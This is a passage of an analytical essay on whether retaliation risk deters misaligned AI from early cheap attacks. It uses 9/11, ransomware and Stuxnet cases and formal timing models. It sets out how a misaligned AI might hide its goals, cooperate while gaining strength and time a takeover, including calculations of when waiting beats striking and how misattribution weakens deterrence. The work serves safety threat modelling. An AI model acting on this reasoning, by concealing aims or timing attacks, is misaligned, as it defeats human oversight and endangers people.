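# Retaliation risk as a reason for misaligned AI to avoid premature cheap attacks

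## The retaliation argument and the reply to it

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. A system far too weak to take control of the world could still do a lot of harm, for example by shutting down a hospital's network or wrecking a company's data. The retaliation argument holds that a misaligned AI that understood its situation would avoid these smaller attacks, because people would respond by shutting it down, retraining it or restricting AI development, leaving it worse off than if it had done nothing. The waiting reply accepts that reasoning but draws a more pessimistic conclusion, that the same AI has a reason to hide its aims and to attack once nobody can respond.

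Both arguments concern cheap attacks. A cheap attack is a harmful act that takes few resources compared with the damage it does, and that does not by itself give the attacker control. It is premature if the attacker cannot yet survive the response. Retaliation here means any response that leaves the attacker worse off, whether or not anyone intends it as punishment. Examples include shutting an AI down and fixing the security hole it used.

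### Cheap attacks by people, and what followed

The attacks of September 11, 2001 show how far an attack's cost and its damage can come apart. The 9/11 Commission, the bipartisan panel that investigated them, put the cost of the plot at between $400,000 and $500,000. For that money, nineteen men with small knives, box cutters and cans of Mace or pepper spray took over four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Roth, Greenburg and Wille, in *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, a staff study for the Commission, found that the hijackers' spending in the United States went mainly on flight training, travel and living expenses. They even sent about $26,000 back in the last days. Al-Qaeda, the group behind the plot, was raising roughly $30 million a year, so the whole operation used up less than 2% of a year's income. Its leader, Osama bin Laden, later set $500,000 of spending against more than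 $500 billion of American losses, as CBS News reported, which would be a million dollars of damage for every dollar spent. (That was propaganda, and the larger figure includes the aftermath as well as the attack.)

In response, American and Afghan forces toppled the Taliban, the Islamist movement that governed Afghanistan and sheltered al-Qaeda. According to Byman's *Judging al-Qaida's record, Part II*, al-Qaeda had lost over four fifths of its Afghanistan-based members by the end of 2001. It also lost its haven and much of its standing among other jihadists, who blamed bin Laden for the fall of what they saw as the world's only Islamic government. By Byman's account, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks, had an inkling of this as he watched the towers fall: "I think we bit off more than we can chew."

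Scholars disagree about how much of the retaliation bin Laden expected, though on either account he misjudged its scale. Byman thinks al-Qaeda anticipated American retaliation and may have wanted it, hoping to trap the United States in the kind of war that had worn down the Soviet Union. Lahoud (2021), in *Bin Laden's Catastrophic Success*, drew on 96,000 files from the compound where American forces killed bin Laden, and she concludes that he never anticipated a war. He predicted that Americans would protest in the streets and demand withdrawal from Muslim countries, and he had no plan for keeping his organisation alive. In a 2004 video, he boasted that it was easy to "provoke and bait" the Bush administration (ABC News, *Full Transcript of Bin Laden Video*, 2004). But he was speaking three years after the attacks to an audience he wanted to impress, so the private papers deserve more weight.

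In October 2000 al-Qaeda bombed the destroyer USS Cole, killing 17 sailors, and the United States did not strike back. President Clinton and his advisers were waiting for a firm conclusion about who was responsible. President Bush and his advisers accepted that al-Qaeda had done it but disliked the military options. The 9/11 Commission wrote that bin Laden may well have inferred that attacks on that scale were "risk free". A would-be attacker has little reason to hold back if it expects the victim to be slow to establish who attacked it, or unwilling to retaliate even when it knows.

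DarkSide, a criminal group that supplied ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), faced a faster but smaller response. On May 7, 2021, hackers used its software to attack Colonial Pipeline, which delivers an estimated 45% of the fuel consumed on the US East Coast. The company halted its pipeline and paid $4.4 million in cryptocurrency, according to CyberScoop's *DOJ seizes $2.3 million in cryptocurrency payments from Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack* (2021). Within about a week, someone writing as DarkSide's operator announced that the group had lost its blog, its payment server and the money in its wallet. The group stopped supplying its software to affiliated hackers "due to the pressure from the U.S.", as The Hacker News reported. In June the Department of Justice announced that it had seized 63.7 of the roughly 75 bitcoins Colonial had paid. This was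 85% of the coins, but they were worth only about half of the original dollar payment because the price of bitcoin had dropped.

It is harder to say whether DarkSide ended up worse off. Zero Day's *Darkside Retreats to the Dark* raised the possibility that the group had staged part of its own collapse to cheat its affiliates. DarkSide's wallet had taken in $17.5 million since March, but held only $5 million when somebody emptied it. Robert M. Lee, head of the security firm Dragos, thought the shutdown was "almost certainly a rebranding attempt". If so, the group gave up its name, some servers and one ransom, but kept most of its earnings.

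Some groups survive even a very large response. The Taliban lost its government after the September 11 attacks, although it did not carry them out and its chief, Mullah Omar, had opposed attacking the United States. It then fought an insurgency for nearly twenty years and returned to power in August 2021, when it took Kabul as American forces withdrew. Byman credits the endurance of Hamas and Hezbollah to local populations that can refill their ranks, and the Taliban had that kind of base too. Al-Qaeda did not, but the response helped it survive. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 brought it new recruits and seemed to confirm its message, according to Brookings' *The History of Al Qaeda*. So retaliation can be ruinous without destroying an enemy, and an attacker willing to wait two decades might accept the losses.

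### The argument in steps

The hopeful thought is that bin Laden blundered, and that an AI with better foresight would not. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

1. The AI is strategic: it predicts how others will respond and chooses its actions accordingly.
2. If it made a cheap attack, people would trace the attack to it.
3. People would then respond forcefully.
4. The response would cost the AI more, by the measure of its own goals, than the attack gained.
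5. So the AI refrains from the attack.

The human cases suggest how each premise could fail. Bin Laden misjudged the response. The US government was slow to blame al-Qaeda for the bombing of the USS Cole and then unwilling to act. DarkSide may have gained more than it lost despite the crackdown.

The AI's decision depends on how it predicts people will respond, which may differ from what they would actually do. If it overrates human investigators, it will hold back from an attack it could have got away with, and if it underrates them, it will attack and get caught. Retaliation also requires more than one uncertain step, and the probabilities of those steps multiply. If the AI sees a one-half chance that people trace the attack, and a one-half chance that they respond forcefully once they have traced it, it should count only a quarter of the possible loss against the gain. The expected loss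 can therefore be considerably smaller than the possible loss, even when each step looks fairly likely.

The argument covers only attacks that an AI makes for its own ends. If a terrorist uses an obedient AI to design a weapon, whether the threat of retaliation deters the attack depends on what the terrorist, not the AI, expects to lose.

### The reply in steps

The waiting reply starts from the same premise about the AI and adds one about the future:

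1. The AI is strategic.
2. People would retaliate if it revealed its aims, through an attack or in any other way, while they still could.
3. Retaliation no longer works once the AI has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to win against all opposition.
4. The AI expects a good enough chance that it, or a successor with the same goals, will reach that point, and waiting for it costs less than retaliation would.
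5. So the AI hides its aims, cooperates, and attacks later.

The reply is compatible with the retaliation argument. Someone who accepts both would expect few small attacks from strategic misaligned systems but would still expect a large one. The reply adds the premise that the AI expects a better moment to attack, once it is beyond human reach. That premise fails if the AI sees no prospect of ever getting there.

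The reply comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom was answering a slightly different reassurance, that developers could test an AI in a closed environment and release it only if it behaved well. Bostrom replied that behaving well in the test serves friendly and unfriendly AIs equally. An unfriendly AI that is smart enough will see that cooperating is the way to get released, and will show what it wants only when "human opposition is ineffectual". In what he called the treacherous turn, the AI cooperates while it is weak, and more so as it gets smarter, but once it is strong enough it strikes "without warning or provocation" and remakes the world to suit its own goals. He imagined a history in which driverless vehicles and military drones have fewer accidents as they get smarter, so people learn the rule "the smarter the AI, the safer it is" just before it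 stops being true.

An AI may start hiding its intentions even if it had nothing to hide at first. In one of Bostrom's examples, developers build an AI to make their project's sponsor happy. While its options are limited, it does this by giving useful answers and earning money. Then it becomes smart enough to work out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. It goes ahead if it is already too powerful to stop, but otherwise it may keep the idea to itself until it is. The prospect of interference makes concealment useful to the AI, which counts against taking comfort in the threat of retaliation.

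John Danaher, a philosopher who reviewed the argument on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), found it plausible but thought it had troubling implications. If a dangerous AI behaves just like a safe one, no amount of good behaviour can rule out a treacherous turn, and for all anyone knows a dangerous AI already exists and is waiting to act. He expected Bostrom to grant that plenty of reassuring evidence makes a treacherous turn much less likely, but found no such qualification in the chapter. Such evidence does help, up to a point. In an invented example of 100 systems, 90 have the intended goals, 5 are misaligned and careless, and 5 are misaligned and strategic. Tests that catch every careless system leave 95, of which 5 are dangerous, so the risk that any given system is misaligned falls from 10% to about 5%. More tests of the same sort will not lower the risk further, because the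 strategic systems pass them all. Lowering it further takes evidence that the AI cannot control, such as a reliable reading of its internal workings, or a test that it mistakes for a real opportunity.

The more the risk of retaliation deters misaligned AI from attacking early, the fewer warning shots people will get. Warning shots are AI incidents short of catastrophe that show people a danger in time to act on it. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write, "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." They expect any AI disaster that people survive to come from a much dumber system, and they doubt that people would learn the right lesson from it.

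### What retaliation could take from an AI

The claim that retaliation would cost an AI more than it gained depends on what the AI has to lose. There are at least five things:

- Its running copies. People can switch these off.
- Its current goals. Developers can retrain the system until it pursues something else. A captured militant can keep his convictions, but a retrained AI may not. For a system that cares about results this could be worse than shutdown, since its retrained version might work against what it used to want.
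- Its access to tools and networks. DarkSide's hosting provider took its servers offline, at the request of law enforcement according to the message in the operator's name. An AI company can withdraw passwords, internet access and permissions in much the same way.
- Undefended targets. An attack gives its method away. On September 11 the passengers of the fourth plane knew by then that the country was under attack, and they forced it down in a Pennsylvania field 77 minutes after the first plane had hit its tower.
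- The freedom of other AI systems. After the Colonial attack a widely used crime forum cut ties with ransomware groups in general, according to ITPro's *Ransomware operators in turmoil after Colonial Pipeline backlash*. People might likewise respond to one AI's attack by restricting all of them.

How much these losses matter to an AI depends on its goals. Bostrom pointed out that an AI might not mind termination if it expected its developers to build a successor with a similar goal. It might even malfunction on purpose, in a way that misled the engineers into thinking they had understood the problem, so that they would trust the next system more. Such an AI would lose far more from restrictions on developing its successors than from being switched off.

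Some differences between an AI and a militant group make the AI harder to suppress, and others make it easier. Developers can copy an AI, and each copy has all the skills of the original, so destroying some copies achieves little if others survive. Al-Qaeda could not replace its experienced members this way. In a document from bin Laden's compound that Byman quotes, one of its senior leaders complained that when experienced men died, less experienced ones took their place and would repeat old mistakes. An AI has no territory for an army to invade, but it also has no mountains to retreat to or sympathetic villages to recruit from. It depends on computers that people own, power and maintain. While all its copies run on its developer's machines, the developer can stop every one of them in an afternoon, which makes it much easier to suppress than the Taliban. A copy that got out onto other machines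 would be a harder case, closer to DarkSide returning under a new name, but it would still need somebody's hardware to run on.

Later sections test the premises separately. "When a small attack is worth its cost" takes the claim that the AI loses more from retaliation than it gains from the attack and turns it into a formula for when to attack. "Small attacks that retaliation does not deter" looks for cases where that claim fails, or where nobody can trace the attack. "Whether the AI gives up or waits" examines the waiting reply's premise that the AI has a good enough future to wait for. Two sections test whether real systems are strategic in the required sense: "Why some AI systems might attack too early anyway", and "What AI agents did in the 2026 hacking incidents", which covers AI agents that broke into outside companies' systems. "How strongly people retaliate against AI attacks" uses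 the political reaction to those break-ins to test the premise that people would respond forcefully, and "What the retaliation argument supports" draws the conclusions.

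## When a small attack is worth its cost

Suppose, as a simple illustration, that an AI is considering a small attack that would bring it a gain of g. Let W be the value, by the measure of the AI's own goals, of everything it expects to get in the future if it leaves the attack alone. Let a be the chance of attribution, meaning that people work out who carried out the attack, and let l be the share of W that the AI would then expect to lose. If it refrains, it keeps all of W. If it attacks, it gets g but loses a × l × W on average. So the attack pays only if

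g > a × l × W

With W = 100, a = 0.3 and l = 0.5, the right-hand side is 15. The AI should pass up any small attack worth less than 15% of its whole future, even though people would probably never trace the attack to it.

The inequality doesn't include the damage to the victims. Bin Laden valued damage for its own sake, so a very destructive attack was worth a lot to him. An AI that wants computing power gains nothing from crashing a hospital's network, and many of the cheap attacks people worry about would be worth close to zero to it even if nobody retaliated. Stealing money or passwords is different because the AI can use them later, and g includes the value of that use.

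Punishment also deters an AI less when it has less to lose. If the human response to one attack halves the AI's prospects, W falls to 50, and the next attack only has to be worth more than 7.5. If an AI expects its developer to delete it next week and its W is 2, it would attack for anything worth more than 0.3.

The inequality treats W as known. But for a misaligned AI that intends to attack eventually, much of W may come from the chance to attack later, under better conditions. In that case, calculating W requires working out the best time to attack.

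### Saving a surprise for the right moment

Military planners have also faced this problem. By 1942 the British had found all the German spies in Britain, and they used the ones they controlled to send Germany true reports, so that Germany would believe one large lie when it mattered. In his memoir, *A Passion for Cooperation*, Axelrod (2023) describes the harm those true reports did as something the British had to accept while they waited. The British used the agents' credibility to deceive Germany about the Normandy landings of 1944, and Germany still kept a large number of troops at Pas de Calais several days after the real attack.

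The political scientist Robert Axelrod modeled this kind of choice in *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979). He grouped together double agents, cracked codes, spies and new weapons. Using any of them risks revealing it, so its owner has to decide whether the current event is important enough to justify that risk.

He illustrated the choice with a dice game in which waiting for a better roll helps only up to a point. Under one set of rules that produces his figures, a player pays $3.50 for each roll and can stop after any roll to collect $3 for every pip showing. Always stopping at the first roll makes $7 on average. Holding out for a three or better makes $8.25 on average, which is the best possible. Holding out for a six loses $3 on average, because the player pays for so many rolls.

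The calculation can also favour striking now. Itzik Ben-Israel, a retired Israeli general, told Axelrod that he had used the model in 1982, when Israel was deciding whether to use secret weapons against Syrian missiles in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. Israeli doctrine was to save them for a general war. Ben-Israel estimated the variables, concluded that the moment was important enough to use them, and persuaded his superiors. Israel shot down 87 Syrian fighter planes and lost none. The weapons worked, but we can't tell from this whether a better occasion to use them would have come along.

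### The model, step by step

Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), adapted the model to computer attacks. The attacker has what they call a resource, which is some means of exploiting a weakness in the target's computers. It might rely on a zero-day exploit, a way of using a software flaw that the defenders do not know about yet. Each period, say each year, the attacker sees how much is at stake and decides whether to use the resource. It knows how likely high and low stakes are in general, but not when a high-stakes event will come. The symbols are:

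- s, the stakes in the current period.
- T, the threshold. The attacker uses the resource whenever s is at least T, so choosing T is the whole decision.
- Pr(s ≥ T), the chance that the stakes in a given period reach the threshold.
- G(T), the average gain when the attacker does use the resource.
- S, the stealth, which is the chance that the resource will still work next period if the attacker uses it now.
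- P, the persistence, which is the chance that the resource will still work next period if the attacker leaves it alone.
- w, the discount factor. At 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today.
- V, the value of having the resource at all.

If the attacker uses the resource, it gains G(T) on average, and with probability S it still has the resource next period, which is worth wV today. So using it is worth G(T) + wSV. If the attacker holds back, it gains nothing now but keeps the resource with probability P, which is worth wPV. Weighting the two cases by how often they happen gives

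V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

V appears on both sides because the attacker faces the same problem again next period. Collecting the V terms on the left and dividing gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, with w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.4. An attacker with a threshold of 3 attacks at four of the six possible stakes and gains 4.5 on average when it does, so the numerator is 4/6 × 4.5 = 3. The denominator is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, so the resource is worth 3 / 0.52, or about 5.77. Axelrod and Iliev calculated this value for every threshold and a range of persistences, with stealth set at half the persistence. Some of their results follow, with the best policy for each persistence in bold.

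| Attack when stakes are at least | P = 0.1 | P = 0.5 | P = 0.8 | P = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **3.66** | 4.52 | 5.47 | 6.36 |
| 2 | 3.52 | **4.52** | 5.75 | 7.02 |
| 3 | 3.19 | 4.29 | **5.77** | 7.50 |
| 4 | 2.68 | 3.77 | 5.43 | **7.69** |
| 5 | 1.98 | 2.93 | 4.58 | 7.33 |
| 6 | 1.09 | 1.70 | 2.94 | 5.71 |

(At P = 0.5 a threshold of 2 beats a threshold of 1 only in the third decimal place.)

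A resource that will probably be useless next year is best used today, whatever the stakes, while one that will stay useful indefinitely is worth saving for stakes of 4 or more. Thresholds near the best one give similar value, so an attacker loses little by misjudging it slightly. But holding out for stakes of 6 when P = 0.8 loses about half the value.

Stealth has the opposite effect. Axelrod and Iliev also held persistence at 0.8 and varied stealth. At S = 0.1 the best threshold is 3, and the resource is worth 4.29. At S = 0.5 the best threshold drops to 2. At S = 0.8 using the resource is no more likely to expose it than leaving it alone, so there is no reason to hold back. The best threshold drops to 1, and the resource's value rises to 12.50.

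A little more algebra connects all this to the inequality at the start. In a period with stakes s, attacking is worth s + wSV and holding back is worth wPV. So the attacker should strike when

s > w(P − S)V

P − S is how much the attack raises the chance of losing the resource, which corresponds to a × l. The discounted value of the resource, wV, corresponds to W. In the worked example, the right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.08, so the attacker should pass up an attack worth 2 but take one worth 3. This improves on the simple inequality because V is calculated from the attacker's future opportunities rather than guessed.

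### When rare events matter most

If the stakes never change, waiting gains nothing, so the best policy is to use the resource as soon and for as long as possible. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals who exploit stolen credit card details, and they think a terrorist group bent on causing harm may also see its stakes as fairly constant. The ransomware group DarkSide would also fit, since ransom money is worth the same to it whichever company pays.

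International politics is different, because the biggest events matter far more than ordinary ones. Axelrod and Iliev suggest representing this with a die that pays 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. They do not publish values for it, but their formula supplies them. With w = 0.9 and stealth at only 0.1, so that an attack nearly always gives the resource away, the values are:

| Attack when stakes are at least | P = 0.1 | P = 0.5 | P = 0.8 | P = 1.0 |
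|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **11.5** | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 11.4 | 12.2 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 12.7 | 14.3 | 15.6 |
| 8 | 10.3 | **12.8** | 15.7 | 18.5 |
| 16 | 8.8 | 11.9 | **16.3** | 21.6 |
| 32 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 13.9 | **22.7** |

The values in the top row are all the same because persistence only matters when a resource is left unused, and this attacker strikes every period. Otherwise persistence makes a large difference. The attacker should strike at once when P = 0.1, but wait for a roll of at least 8 when P = 0.5, at least 16 when P = 0.8, and 32 when P = 1.0. At the same stealth and P = 0.8, the attacker should strike on four rolls out of six with the ordinary die but only two with the skewed die.

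Axelrod and Iliev therefore conclude that low stealth, high persistence, and large stakes in rare events favour patience. A misaligned AI could easily face all three conditions. A first attack might expose it for good, it might expect to go unnoticed for a long time if it behaved well, and it would value control of the world far more than anything it could gain from a small attack.

A long quiet spell is weak evidence that no such attacker exists. An attacker that waits for stakes of 32 has a 16% chance of doing nothing for ten periods in a row. In his memoir, Axelrod suggests that this is a main reason why nations are often overconfident about predicting their opponents. They see no surprises in minor events and conclude that the other side has none planned, when the stakes have not yet been high enough. He adds that watching more closely can make an unsophisticated observer easier to fool,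 because it gives the other side more patterns of behaviour to fake. Developers who monitor an AI's everyday conduct should take this risk seriously. Axelrod's proposed remedy is to draw better inferences from what one sees.

### Estimating stealth and persistence

Some of Axelrod and Iliev's figures suggest that an attacker could once hold a software flaw in reserve with little risk of losing it. Hundreds of flaws were found in the browsers Chrome and Firefox over three years, but only 3 to 5% were independently found by someone else, which would put persistence close to 1. Stealth could also be high. The average zero-day attack lasted 312 days, and one study found that around 30% of published vulnerabilities were still unpatched a month later. These figures are more than a decade old and date from a time when people, rather than AIs, searched for flaws.

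An attacker has reason to use an exploit sooner when more people are searching for flaws. Axelrod and Iliev make this argument about the market for zero-day exploits, where they cite reports of prices above $100,000. As people put more effort into finding flaws, it becomes more likely that someone else will find a given flaw and sell it to the target. This lowers the exploit's persistence, and therefore the threshold for using it. AI tools that find and fix flaws quickly would have the same effect on an AI holding an exploit in reserve. Each flaw would be worth less to the AI, but the AI would also have less reason to save it for a large attack.

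For an AI, though, people's trust may be a more important resource than a software flaw, because trust gives it access to everything else. A small attack mainly puts that trust at risk. Persistence is then the chance that a well-behaved AI will still be running in the next period, unnoticed and with the same goals. An AI could be excellent at hiding and still have low persistence, because its developer might retrain it or replace it with a newer model for reasons unrelated to suspicion.

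### Stuxnet and the rare-earth embargo

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to four historical cases. The best known is Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel used against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It damaged centrifuges by speeding them up in short bursts, while the control panel kept showing normal readings. It went undetected for 17 months and temporarily disabled 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges. Axelrod and Iliev estimate that it delayed Iran's programme by about six months.

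Axelrod and Iliev judge that Stuxnet had good stealth but poor persistence, because it relied on four zero-day exploits. The stakes were also high, since delaying Iran's nuclear programme would be worth much less once Iran could build a bomb. These factors all favour early use, and the worm was apparently used early. The claim about persistence is less certain than it looks, though. If each flaw had a 5% chance of rediscovery over three years, as in the browser data, the probability that none of the four would be rediscovered in a given year is about 93%. Exploits can also stop working for other reasons, such as a change of equipment at the plant, but Axelrod and Iliev give no figures for that.

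Stuxnet also escaped from Natanz, which its makers apparently did not plan for. Its discovery broke a precedent against using cyber attacks for industrial sabotage. It also alerted the people who run infrastructure in the United States and elsewhere to the danger, which Axelrod and Iliev count as a benefit. Shortly afterwards, Iran launched its own wave of attacks on Saudi Arabia and the United States. One spread to 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco, though cleaning up took only a few days. Calculating only whether the worm would work a second time leaves out most of these effects.

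Axelrod and Iliev use China's 2010 rare-earth embargo as an example of striking too early. After Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, China stopped exporting rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. China controlled 97% of world exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited, because it used a weapon with high persistence (likely to remain usable if held back) and very low stealth (unlikely to remain usable after use) on a minor dispute. But China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, and some foreign carmakers had to halt production lines, so the first use had weakened China's leverage much less than they thought.

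These cases illustrate the model but don't really test it. Axelrod and Iliev assign no numbers to any of them, and when an attacker behaves unexpectedly, they can usually find an estimate that explains the behavior. For instance, they were puzzled that the Chinese army carried on routine cyber espionage when the stakes were modest (China denies the espionage). They suggested that the army may have expected low persistence, or high stealth against careless targets. That could be right, but choosing estimates after the fact could also explain almost any timing of an AI attack.

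### Adding punishment

The model has no explicit term for any loss to the attacker except the loss of the resource. Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that this may encourage the use of cyber weapons "early and often". One of their examples is the alleged American tapping of German Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. When the allegation became public, the harm to relations with Germany mattered more than the loss of one source. Axelrod and Iliev write that G(T) should count losses as well as gains, including greater vigilance and broken norms, but their tables don't reflect this. For an AI, these other losses could be most of what matters.

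In the ordinary die example with P = 0.8 and S = 0.4, the attacker strikes at 3 or above. If each attack also brings an average punishment of 2, the best threshold rises to 4. With a punishment of 4 it rises to 5, and with a punishment of 6 no attack is worth making. The exact point at which the attacker becomes willing to strike rises more slowly than the punishment does, because punishment also makes future attacks less attractive and so gives the attacker less reason to save the resource. The first 2 units of punishment move that point from about 2.1 to 3.2.

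That calculation applies the same punishment to every attack, but an AI that gains a decisive strategic advantage has nobody left to punish it. Take the skewed die with P = 0.8 and S = 0.1, and let the 32 stand for a successful takeover. Suppose that every other attack brings a punishment of 10. Before, the best policy was to strike at 16 or 32. Now that policy makes the resource worth 12.9, while holding out for 32 makes it worth 13.9, so the attacker passes up the 16 and waits. The chance of an attack in any given period falls from one in three to one in six, but the only attack left is the one that people cannot survive. With these numbers, the retaliation argument and the waiting reply are both right, because punishment deters the smaller attack but the attacker still waits for a chance to take over.

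### Waiting while growing stronger

Another drawback of the dice model is that each roll is independent of the last, so an attacker's prospects are the same in ten years as they are today. Axelrod noted in 1979 that he was treating the stakes as outside the attacker's control, and that a simple threshold is not always the best rule in models where one period can depend on the one before. An AI's opportunities could depend heavily on how capable it has become, how many copies of it are running, and how much people have entrusted to it.

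Paulson and Griffin raised the same objection about cyber weapons and built a model in which gains can change over time. They prove that when gains and losses stay constant or shrink, the attacker should deploy the weapon immediately or never. Intuitively, waiting only reduces the value of a worthwhile attack, and it won't make a bad one worthwhile.

An attacker that expects its gains to rise can do better by waiting. In a model of the rare-earth dispute where gains had an 80% chance of rising each period, the last available date was the best one in about half of the simulations. These simulations don't show how long an attacker should wait, because the best date was chosen after seeing the whole simulated history, which no real attacker can do.

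An AI whose chance of success is growing can do better by waiting, even if people might discover it first. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of taking over if it tries now, and would have a 10% chance in a year. It values success next year at 90% of success today, and gets nothing if it fails or if people discover it before it tries. Trying now is worth 5% of the value of success today. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10% = 9% of that value, times the chance q that the AI stays undiscovered for the year. So it should wait if 9q is greater than 5, which means q is above about 56%.

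An AI whose strength keeps doubling may wait much longer. Suppose that its chance of success rises each year, from 5% today to 10%, 20%, 40%, 80% and finally 100%, and that it has an 80% chance of staying undiscovered each year. Its best plan is to strike after four years, when its chance of success is 80%. Waiting a fifth year gains it nothing, because its chance of success can no longer double. The AI has only a 41% chance of staying hidden for all four years, so it will probably be discovered before it attacks. It still expects to get more than four times as much as it would by attacking today.

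If the AI had only a 50% chance of staying undiscovered each year, its best plan would be to attack immediately, despite a 95% chance of failing. Better detection therefore catches more of the AIs that wait and gives the rest a reason to attack while they are still weak. For humans, an attack with a 5% chance of success is far better than one with an 80% chance, provided that failed attempts do not do too much damage.

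Growth also gives the AI more to lose from a small attack. If a takeover is worth 1,000 to the AI, the four-year plan is worth about 215 today. Suppose, as in the opening example, that a small attack has a 30% chance of being attributed to the AI, which would then lose half its prospects. The expected loss is about 32, so the AI should turn down any small attack worth less than that. But defences can improve too, and an AI that expects people to get stronger faster than it does has a reason to hurry (see "Whether the AI gives up or waits").

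### Why one model has the AI act at once or never

The growth example puts no value on the time the AI spends cooperating. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) does value that time, and reaches a very different conclusion about timing. In its model, an AI earns one unit of reward in every period it keeps running, and people shut it down with a fixed probability p each period. At any point the AI can confront them, which means seizing control for good. Confrontation always works, but the AI loses C and the current period's reward.

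Write γ for the discount factor, which does the same job as w above. An AI that never confronts anyone collects its reward for as long as it survives, which is worth 1 / [1 − γ(1 − p)]. An AI that confronts people immediately gets γ / (1 − γ) − C, because it is safe from then on. Confrontation pays when C is less than the difference:

C* = γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / [1 − γ(1 − p)]

With γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown, freedom from shutdown is worth 99 periods of reward and cooperation is worth 50.25. The threshold is the difference, so the AI would give up as much as about 48.75 periods of reward to remove a 1% risk. Less patient systems would give up much less. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk, the threshold is about 3.7. With γ = 0.5 and a 50% risk, it is below zero, so the AI would not confront people even if it lost no reward by doing so.

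In Saklakov's model, the AI either acts in the first period or never does, because the shutdown risk and the cost of confrontation are the same in every period and success is always certain. If confrontation is worth it in period 50, it was already worth it in period 0, and by waiting the AI has run 50 needless risks of shutdown. Paulson and Griffin's result for constant gains follows the same pattern. Saklakov acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis would be more complicated if waiting made confrontation less costly or more likely to succeed.

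It makes a large difference if confrontation can fail and failure means shutdown. Even if confrontation brought no other losses, the AI in the main example would need a chance of success above 50.25 / 99, or about 51%, to prefer it to cooperating forever. With a 5% chance, it would cooperate for now. If its chance were growing, it might keep cooperating well past 51%. At 60%, a rise of about 0.2 percentage points per period would make it worth waiting one more period. The act-now-or-never result therefore comes from assuming that the AI is already as strong as it will ever be, and we can infer little from it about an AI that is still gaining power.

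Saklakov also argues that if both sides know the AI stands to gain from confrontation, people have a reason to shut it down first, and peaceful cooperation is unstable. An AI that hides its goals removes this reason, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

The shutdown risk in this model does not depend on how the AI behaves, so the model leaves out retaliation against a small attack. But it can be used to estimate how much the AI would lose from such retaliation. Suppose that an AI with no prospect of taking over makes a small attack, and that people become warier and double its shutdown risk from 1% to 2% per period. With γ = 0.99, this would reduce the value of its future from 50.25 periods of reward to 33.56, so the attack would have to be worth more than 16.7 periods of reward to make up for the loss. A less patient AI, with γ = 0.9, would lose only 0.7 periods of reward, so it would accept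 the extra risk for less than it earns in one period of ordinary work.

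## Small attacks that retaliation does not deter

An AI that values its future highly can still have good reasons for a small attack. People may blame someone else, or they may identify the AI but decide the harm is too minor to act on. The attack may also strengthen the AI enough to justify the risk, and in some cases the AI might want people to respond.

### Attacks that people blame on someone else

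The retaliation argument assumes that people would trace an attack to the AI. It fails if they miss the attack, take it for an accident, or blame a person or a different AI. While Stuxnet was damaging centrifuges at Natanz, the Iranians suspected faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic sabotage, as Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky recount in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020). In 1998, three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into US Department of Defense networks. The department blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from.

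Some responses don't depend on finding the culprit. A company that blames a criminal gang for a break-in will still fix the flaw that allowed it, and a developer that mistakes sabotage for a bug may retrain the AI to remove the bug. So an AI could lose an undefended target, or even its goals, without anyone suspecting it of an attack.

Baliga and colleagues model what such mistakes do to deterrence. Several potential attackers face one defender, and at most one of them gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees some evidence, which may be misleading, and decides whom to punish, if anyone. Punishing an innocent party is costly, so the defender punishes only a suspect who is likely enough to be guilty. Write x for an attacker's gain as a fraction of what punishment would cost it, r₁ for its chance of punishment if it attacks, and r₀ for its chance of punishment if nobody does. It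 attacks if

x > r₁ − r₀

AI systems have less reason to behave if people often shut down innocent ones. The simple inequality in "When a small attack is worth its cost" omitted r₀, the chance that an AI is punished even if it behaves. Suppose r₀ is 20%, because people sometimes mistake honest errors for attacks, and the chance of punishment after an attack is 30%. Attacking then adds only 10 percentage points to the AI's risk. If its prospects are worth 100 and punishment would halve them, it needs a gain of only 5 to make the attack worthwhile, rather than the 15 it would need if r₀ were zero.

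The main result is that one attacker's aggression emboldens all the others. Suppose that AI systems carry out 30 break-ins a year and criminals carry out 20, and that the evidence looks the same either way. Investigators will be 60% sure that an AI was behind any given break-in. If they retaliate whenever they are more than 50% sure, they will retaliate against AI systems. Now suppose the criminals triple their attacks to 60. The chance that an AI was responsible drops to 33%, so the retaliation stops, even though AI systems still carry out 30 break-ins a year. Tools that make hacking easier for criminals could therefore weaken deterrence against misaligned AI.

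This doesn't escalate forever, because if the AI systems attack much more often, they become the likely culprits again. The model has only one equilibrium because suspicion depends on how often each party attacks relative to the others.

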